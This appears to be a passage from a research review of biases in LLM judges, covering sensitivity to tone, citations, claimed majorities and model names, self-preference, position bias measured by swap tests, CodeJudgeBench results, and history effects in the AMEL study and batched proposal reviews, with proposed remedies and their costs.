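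Early findings that judges favor long answers and citations can be misleading about newer judges. GPT-3.5 Turbo favors both citations and padding. Padding the worse answer cut the model's accuracy from 86% to 72%, while padding the better one raised it to 95%. GPT-4o and all the 2026 judges penalize citations.

It is less clear whether judges are wrong to punish these citations. GPT-4-Turbo invented them, and some are absurd. One answer about the life of a bird quotes Nelson Mandela confirming, in 1994, that the last step is for the bird to leave its nest. Made-up quotations changed more verdicts than made-up books or web addresses, which would make sense if judges were reacting to implausibility. A test with real citations would settle the question, but the study did not include one. The case against the judges is stronger for padding because they were instructed to disregard length, though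 repetition also makes an answer less clear.

### Tone or clarity?

Tone had the largest effect in the study. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, with instructions to keep the content, length and conclusion. Rewriting the better answer cut the typical judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%, which is below chance. The judge therefore preferred the muddled answer to the better, emotional one more often than not.

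Both answers in these pairs are correct, and the better one is better only because it is clearer and more coherent. One angry rewrite in the study opens with a complaint about having to spell things out, then hurries through the sum. If rewriting the better answer also made it less clear, it removed that advantage, and a changed verdict may be right. A rude answer is arguably also less helpful, and helpfulness is one of the criteria in the prompt. Nobody checked how clear the rewrites were, so the drop to 42% is best read as an upper limit on the effect of tone alone.

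In a separate version of the test, the typed models judged each pair on six criteria, one at a time. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone lowered its probability of winning by 0.25 on accuracy and 0.26 on helpfulness, although the rewrite was supposed to leave the facts unchanged. This looks like a real bias, because the tone counted against answers even on accuracy, which is unrelated to tone.

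The other result suggests that rewriting made some answers worse. Some rewrites changed almost every LLM judge's verdict and others changed almost none, and differences between prompts accounted for 90% of the variation. People would have to judge the same pairs to show whether the rewrites that changed almost every verdict were worse answers.

A cheerful rewrite of the better answer flipped 33% of the typical typed model's verdicts, while sad, angry and fearful rewrites flipped 62% to 73%.

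### Majorities and famous names

A sentence claiming that most people prefer the worse answer biased five of the eight typed models but none of the 2026 LLM judges. For every typed model, claiming a 90% majority changed more verdicts than claiming a 60% majority. In one example from the study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote that popularity doesn't measure accuracy and chose the better answer.

Qwen3.8-27B, which writes an explanation, changed 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance because of claimed majorities, while Perplexity Decider and Clef, two typed models built on it, changed 26 and 27. Writing an explanation may protect a judge, but the typed models also differ from Qwen in their training and in the form of the request, and the study doesn't show which of these differences matters.

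To test the effect of names, the researchers replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names. They always gave the worse answer the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer the name of an old one, such as Llama-2-7B. This biased Kev, Tev1 and D1. Tev1 was the most affected, changing 21 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but it changed only 4 in 100 in response to claims of majority support. No typed model was the most robust on every test.

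### Which verdicts flip

Most cues mainly change verdicts that the judge was unsure about. Excluding cases where the better answer was given an emotional tone or a citation, typed models changed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, and only 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone on the better answer flipped about half of the verdicts above 0.9, and a citation flipped 14%.

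A cue can also change the probability without changing the verdict. For tone, citations on the worse answer and claimed majorities, the typical typed model's probability moved by more than 0.10 while the verdict stayed the same on roughly a fifth of prompts. This matters to anyone who uses the probability as a score, for example to train another model.

Typed models and LLM judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts, so adding a second judge is less of a safeguard than it seems. When a judge of one kind changed its verdict, a judge of the other kind also did 27% of the time, compared with 10% on prompts where the first kept its verdict.

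### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, and family preference is its tendency to favour those of related models. Counting how often a judge picks its own answer can overstate self-preference, because a strong model's answer may be better than the alternatives. Researchers therefore need to hold quality constant.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, tests for self-preference by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gives it. On single questions, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the effect, and removing the rubric didn't weaken it. The outside judges have biases too, so the panel's ranking is only a proxy for true quality.

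Questions with a checkable answer allow a stricter test. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) looks at cases where the judge's own answer is wrong. Picking it isn't enough to show self-preference, because a model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution. The paper therefore uses a second model of similar ability as a baseline:

$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own wrong answer}) - P(\text{picks the other model's wrong answer})$$

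Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one in 40% of cases, and the other model's wrong answer to a correct one in 35% (invented figures). Only the 5-point difference is self-preference. The other 35 points reflect how poor the judge is at these problems, but a simple count would attribute them to self-preference too.

Studies from 2025 had already tried to separate the two. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), some used tasks with verifiable answers and others adjusted for the quality of the text. Judges still preferred their own model family after such an adjustment, and they also favoured models that behave similarly to them.

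The cause of this self-preference is less settled. One possible explanation is that a judge prefers text it finds predictable, and its own text is the most predictable of all. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's own outputs with others that were equally predictable to it. It measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable outputs, the ratio was 1.48 on coding problems and 1.03 on health questions, so predictability could explain nearly all of the effect on health questions but not on code. For code, the ratio reached 1.88 on the outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, since a judge might also be more likely to identify answers it likes as its own.

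Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style as a factor by having judges score selections rather than written text. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared and a small bias against their own selections remained. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had actually made them.

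This fits with the medical study. If a judge's preference depends on how an answer is written, hiding the author's name will do little to reduce it for long written answers, and the preference will not appear when there is no written text. Labels may not always have an effect, though. When Zhao and colleagues told their two small Qwen judges that the first of two code answers came from the judge's own model family, the share of verdicts for that answer rose by less than one percentage point.

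Lukassen and colleagues left self-preference out of their study because typed decision models don't write answers. However, five of the eight models were built from Qwen models, so they could still favour text written by other Qwen models. The study didn't test for that.

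## The order in which two answers are shown

A judge that compares two answers has to read one of them first. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of its place in that order. Researchers detect it with the swap test: they send the prompt with answer A before answer B, send it again with B before A, and compare the verdicts. "A" and "B" here name the answers themselves, wherever they stand. If the judge can't declare a tie, there are four possible outcomes:

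| Verdict with A first | Verdict with B first | Type of pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | Consistent |
| B | B | Consistent |
| A | B | Always first |
| B | A | Always second |

Suppose two judges each compare 100 pairs in both orders (invented figures):

| | Consistent | Always first | Always second | Flip rate | Lean towards first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 80 | 18 | 2 | 20% | 16 points |
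| Judge 2 | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20% | 0 points |

The lean is the share of pairs on which a judge picks the answer shown first in both orders, minus the share on which it picks the answer shown second in both orders. Judge 1 picks the first answer in 116 of its 200 verdicts, and Judge 2 does so in 100 of its 200. Counting only Judge 2's first-answer picks would therefore show no bias, although its verdict changes with the order on a fifth of the pairs.

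Chance alone would also produce Judge 2's balanced pattern, so the test needs a repeat run in the original order. Lukassen and colleagues found a real case that chance doesn't explain. Perplexity Decider favoured neither position overall and repeated every verdict when they sent the same prompt again, but it changed 8% of verdicts when they swapped the answers.

### From the judges of 2023 to those of 2026

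After the first reports of position bias in 2023, Peiyi Wang and colleagues showed that the order of answers could even change how models rank against each other, as Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) recount in *Will the Judge Flip?*. The comparison by Lukassen and colleagues, on 439 everyday questions, suggests that the effect has since shrunk in judges that write text:

| Judge | Changed after a swap | Changed on a repeat | Excess (points) | Place favoured |
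|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 | First |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26% | 5% | 21 | First |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 | First, slightly |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 | Neither |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 | Neither |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 | Neither |
| Tev1 (typed) | 24% | 0% | 24 | Second |
| Clef (typed) | 14% | 0% | 14 | Second |
| Jev (typed) | 10% | 2% | 8 | Second |

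No LLM judge from 2026 had an excess above 6 points, while the eight typed models ranged from 8 to 24. The comparison included only two older judges, both from OpenAI, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The excess may also make less consistent judges look less sensitive to order than they are. A swap changes about as many verdicts for Qwen3.8-27B as for Clef, and Qwen's excess is lower only because Qwen also changes 9% of its verdicts on a repeat. A 2026 study of judge panels found a flip rate of 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. That doesn't contradict the low excess figures, because it is close to the flip rates of Qwen and Claude Haiku before the subtraction.

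### Why other tests find more flips

Much larger figures come from SAGE, a test suite that Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. These are the shares of pairs with conflicting verdicts for some of the 13 judges:

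| Judge | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 38.8% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People (50 questions) | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The judges could declare a tie, and a change from a win to a tie counts as a conflict. The figures also include changes that happened by chance. In the human test, different people judged the two orders, so that row includes ordinary disagreement between people.

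SAGE also measures the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 verdicts on a question to fit one ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard pairs, this averages 4.08. Swapping the order produces conflicting verdicts on 25% of the 15 pairs, and each conflicting pair needs at least one change, so these conflicts account for at least 3.75 changes on average. Circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, therefore add little to the total.

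The similarity of the answers clearly matters, since every judge was far less consistent on the hard pairs. Shaik and colleagues saw a similar gap with four small open models and a fixed prompt, which flipped on 32% to 50% of the pairs in JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, but on 17% to 38% of those in MT-Bench. Lukassen and colleagues used pairs with one answer already marked as preferred, which may often be easier to separate than six answers from the same model. SAGE's judges include none of the five LLMs from 2026, so their low figures may not hold for such similar answers.

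The number of conflicts also depends on the model. On the easy pairs, GPT-5-Chat had twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger models don't always have fewer conflicts, since Qwen3-30B had more than Qwen3-4B on both sets.

Prompts and the way software reads the verdict account for some of the rest. When Feng and colleagues told judges to give a verdict without an explanation, most became less consistent. Qwen3-30B's score on hard pairs worsened by 52%, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. Forcing a choice from the first token, before the judge has reached a verdict, can also inflate the flip rate, as the earlier experiment on small open models showed.

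Feng and colleagues suspected that judges apply different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. When they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for all 15 pairs, conflicts fell by 16.1%, so shifting criteria may explain some of them.

### CodeJudgeBench

Comparisons of code avoid one difficulty, because tests can establish which answer is correct. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *CodeJudgeBench* from three tasks: writing a program (code generation), fixing a faulty one (code repair), and writing a test for a program (unit test generation). The judge sees a correct and an incorrect response and has to pick the correct one. The first version of the paper, *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), reports accuracies for 26 judges, including these:

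| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Self-Taught-70B | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |

Models that reason at length before answering did best, and the small reasoning model Qwen3-8B beat Self-Taught-70B, a much larger model trained specifically to judge. Difficulty also had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 98.9% of the easy code-generation pairs but only 62.2% of the hard ones. On those hard pairs, 21 of the 26 judges scored below the 50% that guessing would give.

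Accuracy differed by up to 14 points depending on whether the correct response came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1 32B favoured the response shown second on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B did better with the correct response first in code generation and second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected.

This accuracy gap measures the judge's lean, not its flip rate. Consistent pairs contribute equally to both accuracies, so they don't affect the gap. An always-first pair counts as right only when the correct answer comes first, and an always-second pair only when it comes second, so the two kinds offset each other. The gap would be 16 points for the invented Judge 1 and zero for Judge 2, although both flip on 20% of pairs. A gap of 14 points therefore means that the judge flips on at least 14% of pairs, and possibly many more.

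Position bias can make a judge fail when it has to find a correct program among several. In one version of this task, the judge had to prefer the correct program to every faulty one, with the order varying between comparisons, so a single wrong choice meant failure. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B had almost the same accuracy on ordinary code-generation pairs, about 73% and 72%, but they succeeded on 30% and 37% of one set of these harder tasks. *CodeJudgeBench* attributes the difference to AceReason's position bias.

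Jiang and colleagues also tested changes to variable names and misleading comments, and all the models were sensitive to such changes, which agrees with the earlier results on single programs. But ordinary comments seem to help a little. Removing them lowered the average accuracy of twelve judges in the 2025 version from 70.3% to 69.3%, while showing the complete response, including any text around the code, raised it to 71.4%.

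Scores also depended on which model wrote the code. The twelve judges averaged 79% on code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62% on code from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of this gap probably arose because Gemini's pairs were harder, since every judge did worse on them. But QwQ-32B did comparatively well on Claude's code and RM-R1 32B on Gemini's, so style or formatting may influence some verdicts.

### What is known about the cause

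The order in which two answers are shown mostly changes close verdicts. Lukassen and colleagues cite an earlier test of Jev in which swapping the answers flipped 46% of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of the 1,293 with a probability of at least 0.9.

A simple model of the judge accounts for this. Let $m$ be the raw-score advantage that answer A has on its merits, and $b$ the bonus for coming first. The probability that the judge picks A is

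$$p_{\text{A first}} = \sigma(m+b), \qquad p_{\text{A second}} = \sigma(m-b), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The verdict flips when $|b| > |m|$, so a small bonus can change a close call but not a clear one. The bonus can also vary between pairs and even become negative, which would produce a judge like Judge 2.

An apparent bias toward an answer's position may actually be a bias toward its label. In the usual prompt, the first answer is labeled "Assistant A" and the second "Assistant B", so swapping the answers changes both their positions and their labels. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) separated the two effects in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*. They gave three typed models 1,500 pairs each of jokes, chatbot responses and summaries. Each model judged every pair four times: in its original form, with the labels swapped, with the positions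 swapped, and with both swapped.

The effect of order varied by model. Jev favoured the answer shown second on all three tasks, by 2.3 percentage points of probability on both jokes and chatbot responses and by 6.1 on summaries. Perplexity Decider favoured the first answer by 4.6 points on jokes and the second by 4.4 on chatbot responses. Order had almost no effect on Clef Flash, but labelling an answer "B" lowered its probability of being chosen by 8.6 points for jokes and raised it by 8.2 for summaries.

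These results cast some doubt on what an ordinary swap test measures. In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, Clef Flash appeared to favour the answer shown second, but it may have favoured the letter B. Perplexity Decider showed no overall lean in those tests, but it could have had opposite preferences on different kinds of question that cancelled out.

It is still unclear why models have such preferences. As with claimed majorities, Lukassen and colleagues couldn't tell which difference between typed models and text-writing judges matters.

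Shaik and colleagues looked inside the judge for signs that its verdict would change when the answers were swapped. They used Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and always took the most probable token. Repeating the same order changed none of the verdicts on 100 test pairs, while swapping the answers changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge, so the changes on those pairs came from the order rather than chance.

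As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In the run where answer A was shown first, the researchers recorded the activations at one layer just before the judge wrote its verdict. They trained a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to predict whether the verdict would flip when B was shown first. The probe never received any information from the run with B first.

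The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the probability that the probe assigns a higher risk to a random pair whose verdict flips than to one whose verdict doesn't. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 534 JudgeBench pairs, the probes scored from 0.62 for Llama to 0.85 for Qwen3-8B. These scores were 0.06 to 0.11 higher than those of a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, the scores of the two verdict tokens, the answers' lengths and the judge's first choice. Without retraining, the probes scored 0.69 to 0.85 on MT-Bench.

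The activations thus contain information about an upcoming flip that is missing from the judge's stated confidence. They may not cause the flip, however, since a probe can detect information that the model never uses in its decision. The result covers only small models, and people who rent access to a commercial model can't see its activations.

### Remedies and their costs

A sentence in the prompt telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough to remove the bias. Every prompt in the tests by Lukassen and colleagues included this instruction, and all eight typed models and both older LLM judges were still biased. The study did not test prompts without the instruction, so it may have reduced the bias somewhat.

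Shuffling the order requires no extra judgments and helps when comparing two models over many questions. Suppose Judge 1 compares a new model with an old one on its 100 pairs, and the new model wins 56 of the 80 consistent pairs. If the new model's answers always come first, it also wins the 18 pairs where the judge always picks the first answer, and its win rate is 74%. If they always come second, it wins only the other 2 inconsistent pairs, and its win rate is 58%. With a random order, it wins about 66%. However, each verdict on the 20 inconsistent pairs still depends on which answer came first.

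A fixed order can also make a biased judge look accurate. The CALM benchmark's released data always puts the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first answer would score well. Lukassen and colleagues therefore shuffled the order.

Asking the judge in both orders and treating a disagreement as a tie removes the verdicts that depend on order. It doubles the cost, to between $0.62 and $14.56 per thousand pairs for the LLM judges of 2026, and leaves some pairs undecided. Judge 1 would return 20 ties in 100. On SAGE's hard pairs, a quarter of Gemini 2.5 Pro's comparisons would be ties, so the method is of little use to someone who needs a winner each time. Some of the ties would come from chance rather than order.

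If a judge's verdict flips when the two answers swap places, counting it as a tie loses little information. For the four small judges that Shaik and colleagues tested, the verdicts given with answer A first were right on 47% to 51% of the pairs where the verdict flipped, compared with 60% to 69% of the pairs where it didn't.

Offering a "no preference" option takes only one request but doesn't reliably produce ties. Agrawal and Mamidi added this option for their three typed models. On 187 pairs of jokes where most people had preferred neither, Perplexity Decider chose it 88 times, Jev 43 times and Clef Flash 19 times. On 102 pairs of chatbot responses or summaries where people's preferences were evenly balanced, each model chose it once.

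A typed model allows a finer correction, because the software can average the probabilities from the two orders:

$$\bar{p}_A = \frac{p_{\text{A first}} + p_{\text{A second}}}{2}$$

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 when it is shown first and 0.45 when it is shown second, its verdict changes with the order, but the average of 0.575 favours A. In the simple model above, $\bar{p}_A$ exceeds 0.5 exactly when $m$ is positive, so the bonus no longer affects the choice. Each answer also carries each label once, so averaging cancels any constant preference for a letter.

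Averaging also doubles the cost, but even Clef, the most expensive typed model, would cost only about 40 cents per thousand pairs. Accuracy changes little, from a loss of 0.2 points for Kev to a gain of 3.8 points for Tev1, and only Tev1's gain was clearly more than chance. Most text-writing judges return no probability to average.

Confident verdicts rarely flip, so a user could save money by sending the second request only when a typed model's first probability is below, say, 0.9. Probes might also identify which verdicts from open LLM judges need a second request, although Shaik and colleagues didn't measure the savings or the time needed to extract the activations.

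Having several judges vote helps a little. In SAGE, a panel of three strong models had conflicting verdicts on 24.5% of hard pairs, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Having copies of one model debate before voting was usually worse than asking the model once. For Qwen3-4B, debate raised the share of easy pairs with conflicting verdicts from 13% to 33%.

Scoring each answer separately avoids order effects, but often gives both answers the same score. When *CodeJudgeBench* had ten judges score programs from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs tied. QwQ-32B scored the correct program higher on 46% of pairs and the faulty one higher on 7%, and gave equal scores on the rest. Separate scores can also favour one answer when a direct comparison favours the other. In SAGE, GPT-5-Chat's scores and comparisons agreed on 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones.

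## Earlier items judged in the same conversation

A history effect is a change in a verdict caused by other items the judge assessed earlier in the same conversation. It differs from anchoring, in which the judge sees an earlier score or verdict on the same item.

Earlier items in a conversation could bias a later verdict in either direction. A model continues the text it receives, so ten verdicts of "no" might make an eleventh "no" more likely. But ten bad items might instead make the eleventh look good by comparison, so "yes" would become more likely. The largest study of the question is inconsistent about which effect it found.

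### Why items share a conversation or a prompt

The usual reason is cost. Suppose a judge has to check 50 forum posts of 300 tokens each against a rulebook of 2,000 tokens. The figures are invented and leave out the verdicts:

| Method | Input tokens | Cost if repeated text is 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all 50 posts | 17,000 | 17,000 |
| 50 fresh contexts | 115,000 | 26,800 |
| One conversation, one post per turn | 482,500 | 63,550 |

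The last column gives the cost in full-price tokens, assuming the provider offers prompt caching, a discount for prompts that begin with text it has recently processed.

A long conversation is not necessarily cheaper than fresh contexts, because software normally resends the whole conversation with every turn. In this example, the first post goes through the model 50 times. Fresh contexts can also use the cache if each prompt begins with the same rulebook. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) instead describes the long conversation as the cheap choice and the loss of caching as a drawback of fresh contexts. The main saving comes from putting all the posts into one prompt, and it grows with the length of the rulebook. With 20,000 tokens of rules, the single prompt would cost 35,000 tokens and the fresh contexts 133,000.

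Some evaluators also want the judge to see the items together, as a grant panel does when it reads a set of proposals and judges each against the others. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, describe LLM judges that work through a set of proposals in the same way.

A third kind of batch checks one item against several criteria in a single request, which saves the most tokens when the item is long. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected records of coding agents at work that average 49,400 tokens. Checking a record of that length against five criteria in separate requests means sending about 247,000 tokens.

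### Two precursors

The first relevant finding came from few-shot prompts, which show a model labelled examples before the real question. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Tony Zhao and colleagues reported that the model favoured whichever label was most common among the examples (majority-label bias), as well as labels near the end of the prompt. According to Temkit, later work found these biases in models of different sizes, though many more examples could overcome some of them.

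In 2024 Nuo Chen and colleagues had LLMs judge how relevant documents were to a search query. They found that the LLMs scored later documents in a batch lower when earlier ones were high-quality. The researchers called this threshold priming.

Mostly "no" verdicts on earlier items should make a judge harsher if it copies the majority label, and more lenient if it compares each new item with the earlier ones.

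### The AMEL experiment

Temkit tested 12 models for accumulated message effects on LLM judgments (AMEL). The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small open models, answered three yes-or-no questions: whether a piece of code is ready for production, whether a forum comment is appropriate, and whether a meal is a healthy choice. They gave 84,088 answers in the main experiment.

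Each subject had 21 test items: seven clearly good, seven clearly bad and seven borderline. The judge saw each item in a fresh context and again after a history of 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. There were three kinds of history: about 90% "no" answers, about 90% "yes" answers, or an even split. The earlier answers were correct, so a mostly "no" history consisted mainly of bad items. The judge answered ten times at temperature 1 for each cell, meaning each combination of model, item, kind of history and history length.

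In 15.3% of cells, the most common verdict differed from the most common verdict in a fresh context. The share was 29.3% for code and 10.9% for forum comments.

These shares include any differences due to chance, because Temkit didn't run the fresh contexts a second time for comparison, but chance probably explains only a small part of the total. Of the cells for which Temkit calculated the judge's uncertainty, about 88% had readable answers that all agreed in a fresh context, and only 6% had a close split. Even if chance reversed the majority in half of the closely split cells, it would account for about 3 of the 15 percentage points.

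The judge's answers shifted most on items that it had answered inconsistently in a fresh context. The standardised effect (the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts) was 0.36 for the most uncertain items and 0.15 for items it always answered the same way. The judge's uncertainty differed from the difficulty people saw in an item. In 79% of the cells with items that Temkit had labelled borderline, the judge gave the same answer every time in a fresh context.

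The shift was little larger after 50 turns than after 5, and the correlation between history length and shift was below 0.01. The experiment didn't test histories shorter than 5 turns, so the effect could have reached its full size after a single turn.

Temkit also tested 50-turn conversations with 45 balanced turns and five "no" turns placed at the start, at the end or throughout. The shift was nearly the same each time. Temkit concludes that any five biased turns are enough to cause it, but the 45 balanced turns may have caused most of the shift, because balanced histories alone had almost as large an effect as mostly "no" histories in the main experiment.

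### Did the history make "yes" or "no" more likely?

Temkit measures the effect with a bias score:

$$BS = P(r^* \mid \text{history}) - P(r^* \mid \text{fresh context})$$

The target answer $r^*$ is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history and "no" after a mostly "no" one. A positive score therefore means the history made its majority answer more likely. A balanced history has no majority, so Temkit uses "no" as the target.

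The paper's prose doesn't match this definition. Its abstract reports that verdicts move towards the history's majority, and the text adds that even a balanced history moves them towards "no". The mean scores lead to two different accounts:

| History | Mean score | By the definition | By the paper's prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | "Yes" rises 11.3 points | "No" rises 11.3 points |
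| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | "Yes" rises 5.3 points | "Yes" rises 5.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | "Yes" rises 10.1 points | "No" rises 10.1 points |

The prose would be right if every score were a change in the probability of "yes". But by the stated definition, all three histories made "yes" more likely, and the mostly "no" history had the largest effect.

A table in the paper also supports the definition. It lists the raw counts of GPT-4.1 Nano's answers for five forum comments. In a fresh context, the model called "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" inappropriate in all ten runs. After ten turns of mostly "no" (inappropriate) answers, it called the same comment appropriate in all ten. The table gives this change a score of −1, the formula's result when the share of "no" answers falls from 100% to zero.

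The other result, also from GPT-4.1 Nano, concerns first-token probabilities. On the code items, the average probability of "Yes" was 0.13 in a fresh context and higher after both mostly "no" and mostly "yes" histories.

Both checks use a single model, but the table also shows how Temkit calculated the score. Unless the calculation differed for the other models, it is better to interpret the score by its definition, which means that a judge becomes more lenient after rejecting a series of bad items.

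The project's code page, chutapp's *AMEL*, describes only a shift towards the majority judgment in the conversation history. The page covers 11 models, so it predates the June 2026 version of the paper, which added a twelfth and still contains both the definition and the conflicting prose.

The definition also affects the paper's headline average of −0.054, which combines changes in the probability of "no" with changes in the probability of "yes", so shifts in the same direction partly cancel out. The average shift towards "yes" across the three kinds of history is about 9 points.

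The same problem affects the comparison of models, since a model can score near zero even when its answers shift considerably. A model that moved 10 points towards "yes" after every kind of history would score only −0.033, because two of the three shifts count as negative and one as positive. That is close to GPT-5.2's average score of −0.038, which Temkit compares with GPT-4.1 Nano's −0.120 as evidence that stronger models are less affected.

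Temkit also finds that judges follow the history when its majority matches an item's correct answer and resist it otherwise. A general shift towards "yes" would produce the same pattern, because the correct answer is "yes" for 14 of the 21 items in each subject. For these items, a move towards "yes" gets a positive score after a mostly "yes" history and a negative score after a mostly "no" history.

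The shift affected some items much more than others. Borderline items moved about 21 points towards "yes" after mostly "no" histories, 16 after balanced ones and 4 after mostly "yes" ones, while clearly bad items hardly moved. These figures are based on Temkit's regression coefficients and assume the scores are read as defined.

A shift towards "yes" can be an improvement. GPT-4.1 Nano gave "Yes" an average probability of 0.13 on the code items, although a third of them were clearly good and a judge that approved only those would average 0.33. The correctly judged examples in the history may have corrected this excessive strictness. The same kind of threshold shift made Llama 3.1 70B more accurate when a comment called the code correct. An experiment without trustworthy answers for the borderline items can't establish whether the history made the verdicts better or worse overall.

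### Other limits of the experiment

Temkit chose the test items and wrote their original labels, then paid five outside annotators to sort them into the same three categories. All five agreed on only 41% of the items. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, was 0.69 for meals, 0.62 for comments and 0.28 for code. The code items, which people disagreed about most, also showed the largest effect. "Production-ready" is a vague standard for a short piece of code, and a judge might use the earlier examples to interpret it.

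Temkit's software couldn't find a yes or no in 7.1% of the answers. The share was 22% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28% for Qwen3 30B, whose answers often began with something like "This depends on". Missing verdicts were also more common in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after mostly "no" histories (6.3%). Temkit tested filling them in with the least and most favourable verdicts. The overall standardised effect of −0.17 became −0.025 in one case and −0.32 in the other, so it stayed negative but its size is uncertain.

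An earlier version of the software had more ways of recognising "no" than "yes", and it checked for "no" first. Correcting this changed 1,643 answers from "no" to "yes".

A smaller test had three models judge all 21 items in one conversation, so the history consisted of their own verdicts. When the good items came first and the bad ones last, the share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% near the start to 100% by position 14. A judge with no memory would produce almost the same curve, because the items themselves get worse. Temkit concedes this in an appendix, though the main text presents the rise as a self-reinforcing bias.

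Lowering the temperature is unlikely to help. When GPT-4.1 Nano judged code after mostly "no" histories, the average score was −0.28 at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7, and −0.11 at 1. With so few items, the difference could be due to chance.

None of these tests includes a history of ordinary conversation without verdicts, so the cause could be the earlier verdicts, the items judged, or simply the presence of earlier text.

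### Thirty proposals in one batch

Li and Ding provide clearer evidence of the direction of the effect. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 to accept or reject 30 research proposals, all in one context. Each judge did this 200 times, with the proposals in a new random order each time, which gave 6,000 verdicts per judge. Because the order was random, a strong proposal was as likely to come early as late.

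Gemini accepted 73.0% of the proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

Part of the gap could arise even if earlier verdicts had no effect on later ones. Each proposal appears once per batch, so after the judge rejects a weak one, the remaining proposals are slightly stronger on average. The resulting gap would be largest, at 1 in 29 or 3.4 points, if Gemini always accepted the same proposals and always rejected the others. That is less than the gap Li and Ding measured.

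They removed this problem with a statistical model that estimates a separate quality for each proposal. In its simplest form,

$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma(\theta + \beta y + \gamma f + u)$$

Here $\theta$ is the proposal's quality according to the judge, $y$ is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not, and $f$ is 1 only for the first proposal in a batch. The judge's leniency across the whole batch is $u$, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the model of position bias.

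The estimate of $\beta$ was negative for all three judges, so accepting one proposal made each of them less likely to accept the next. Only the last verdict affected Gemini's next one, while the last three affected Claude's, with coefficients of −1.055, −0.380 and −0.311. Suppose Claude would accept a proposal 60% of the time after three rejections. According to these coefficients, it would accept the same proposal 34% of the time if it had accepted only the one immediately before, and 21% if it had accepted the last three. If the proposal came first in the batch, Claude would accept it 91% of the time.

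The models were also stricter in some batches than in others, even though the batches contained the same proposals. The difference was largest for GPT-5.4-mini. With that model, a proposal with a 50% chance of a favorable judgment in an average batch would have a 75% chance in a batch one standard deviation more lenient and a 25% chance in a batch one standard deviation stricter.

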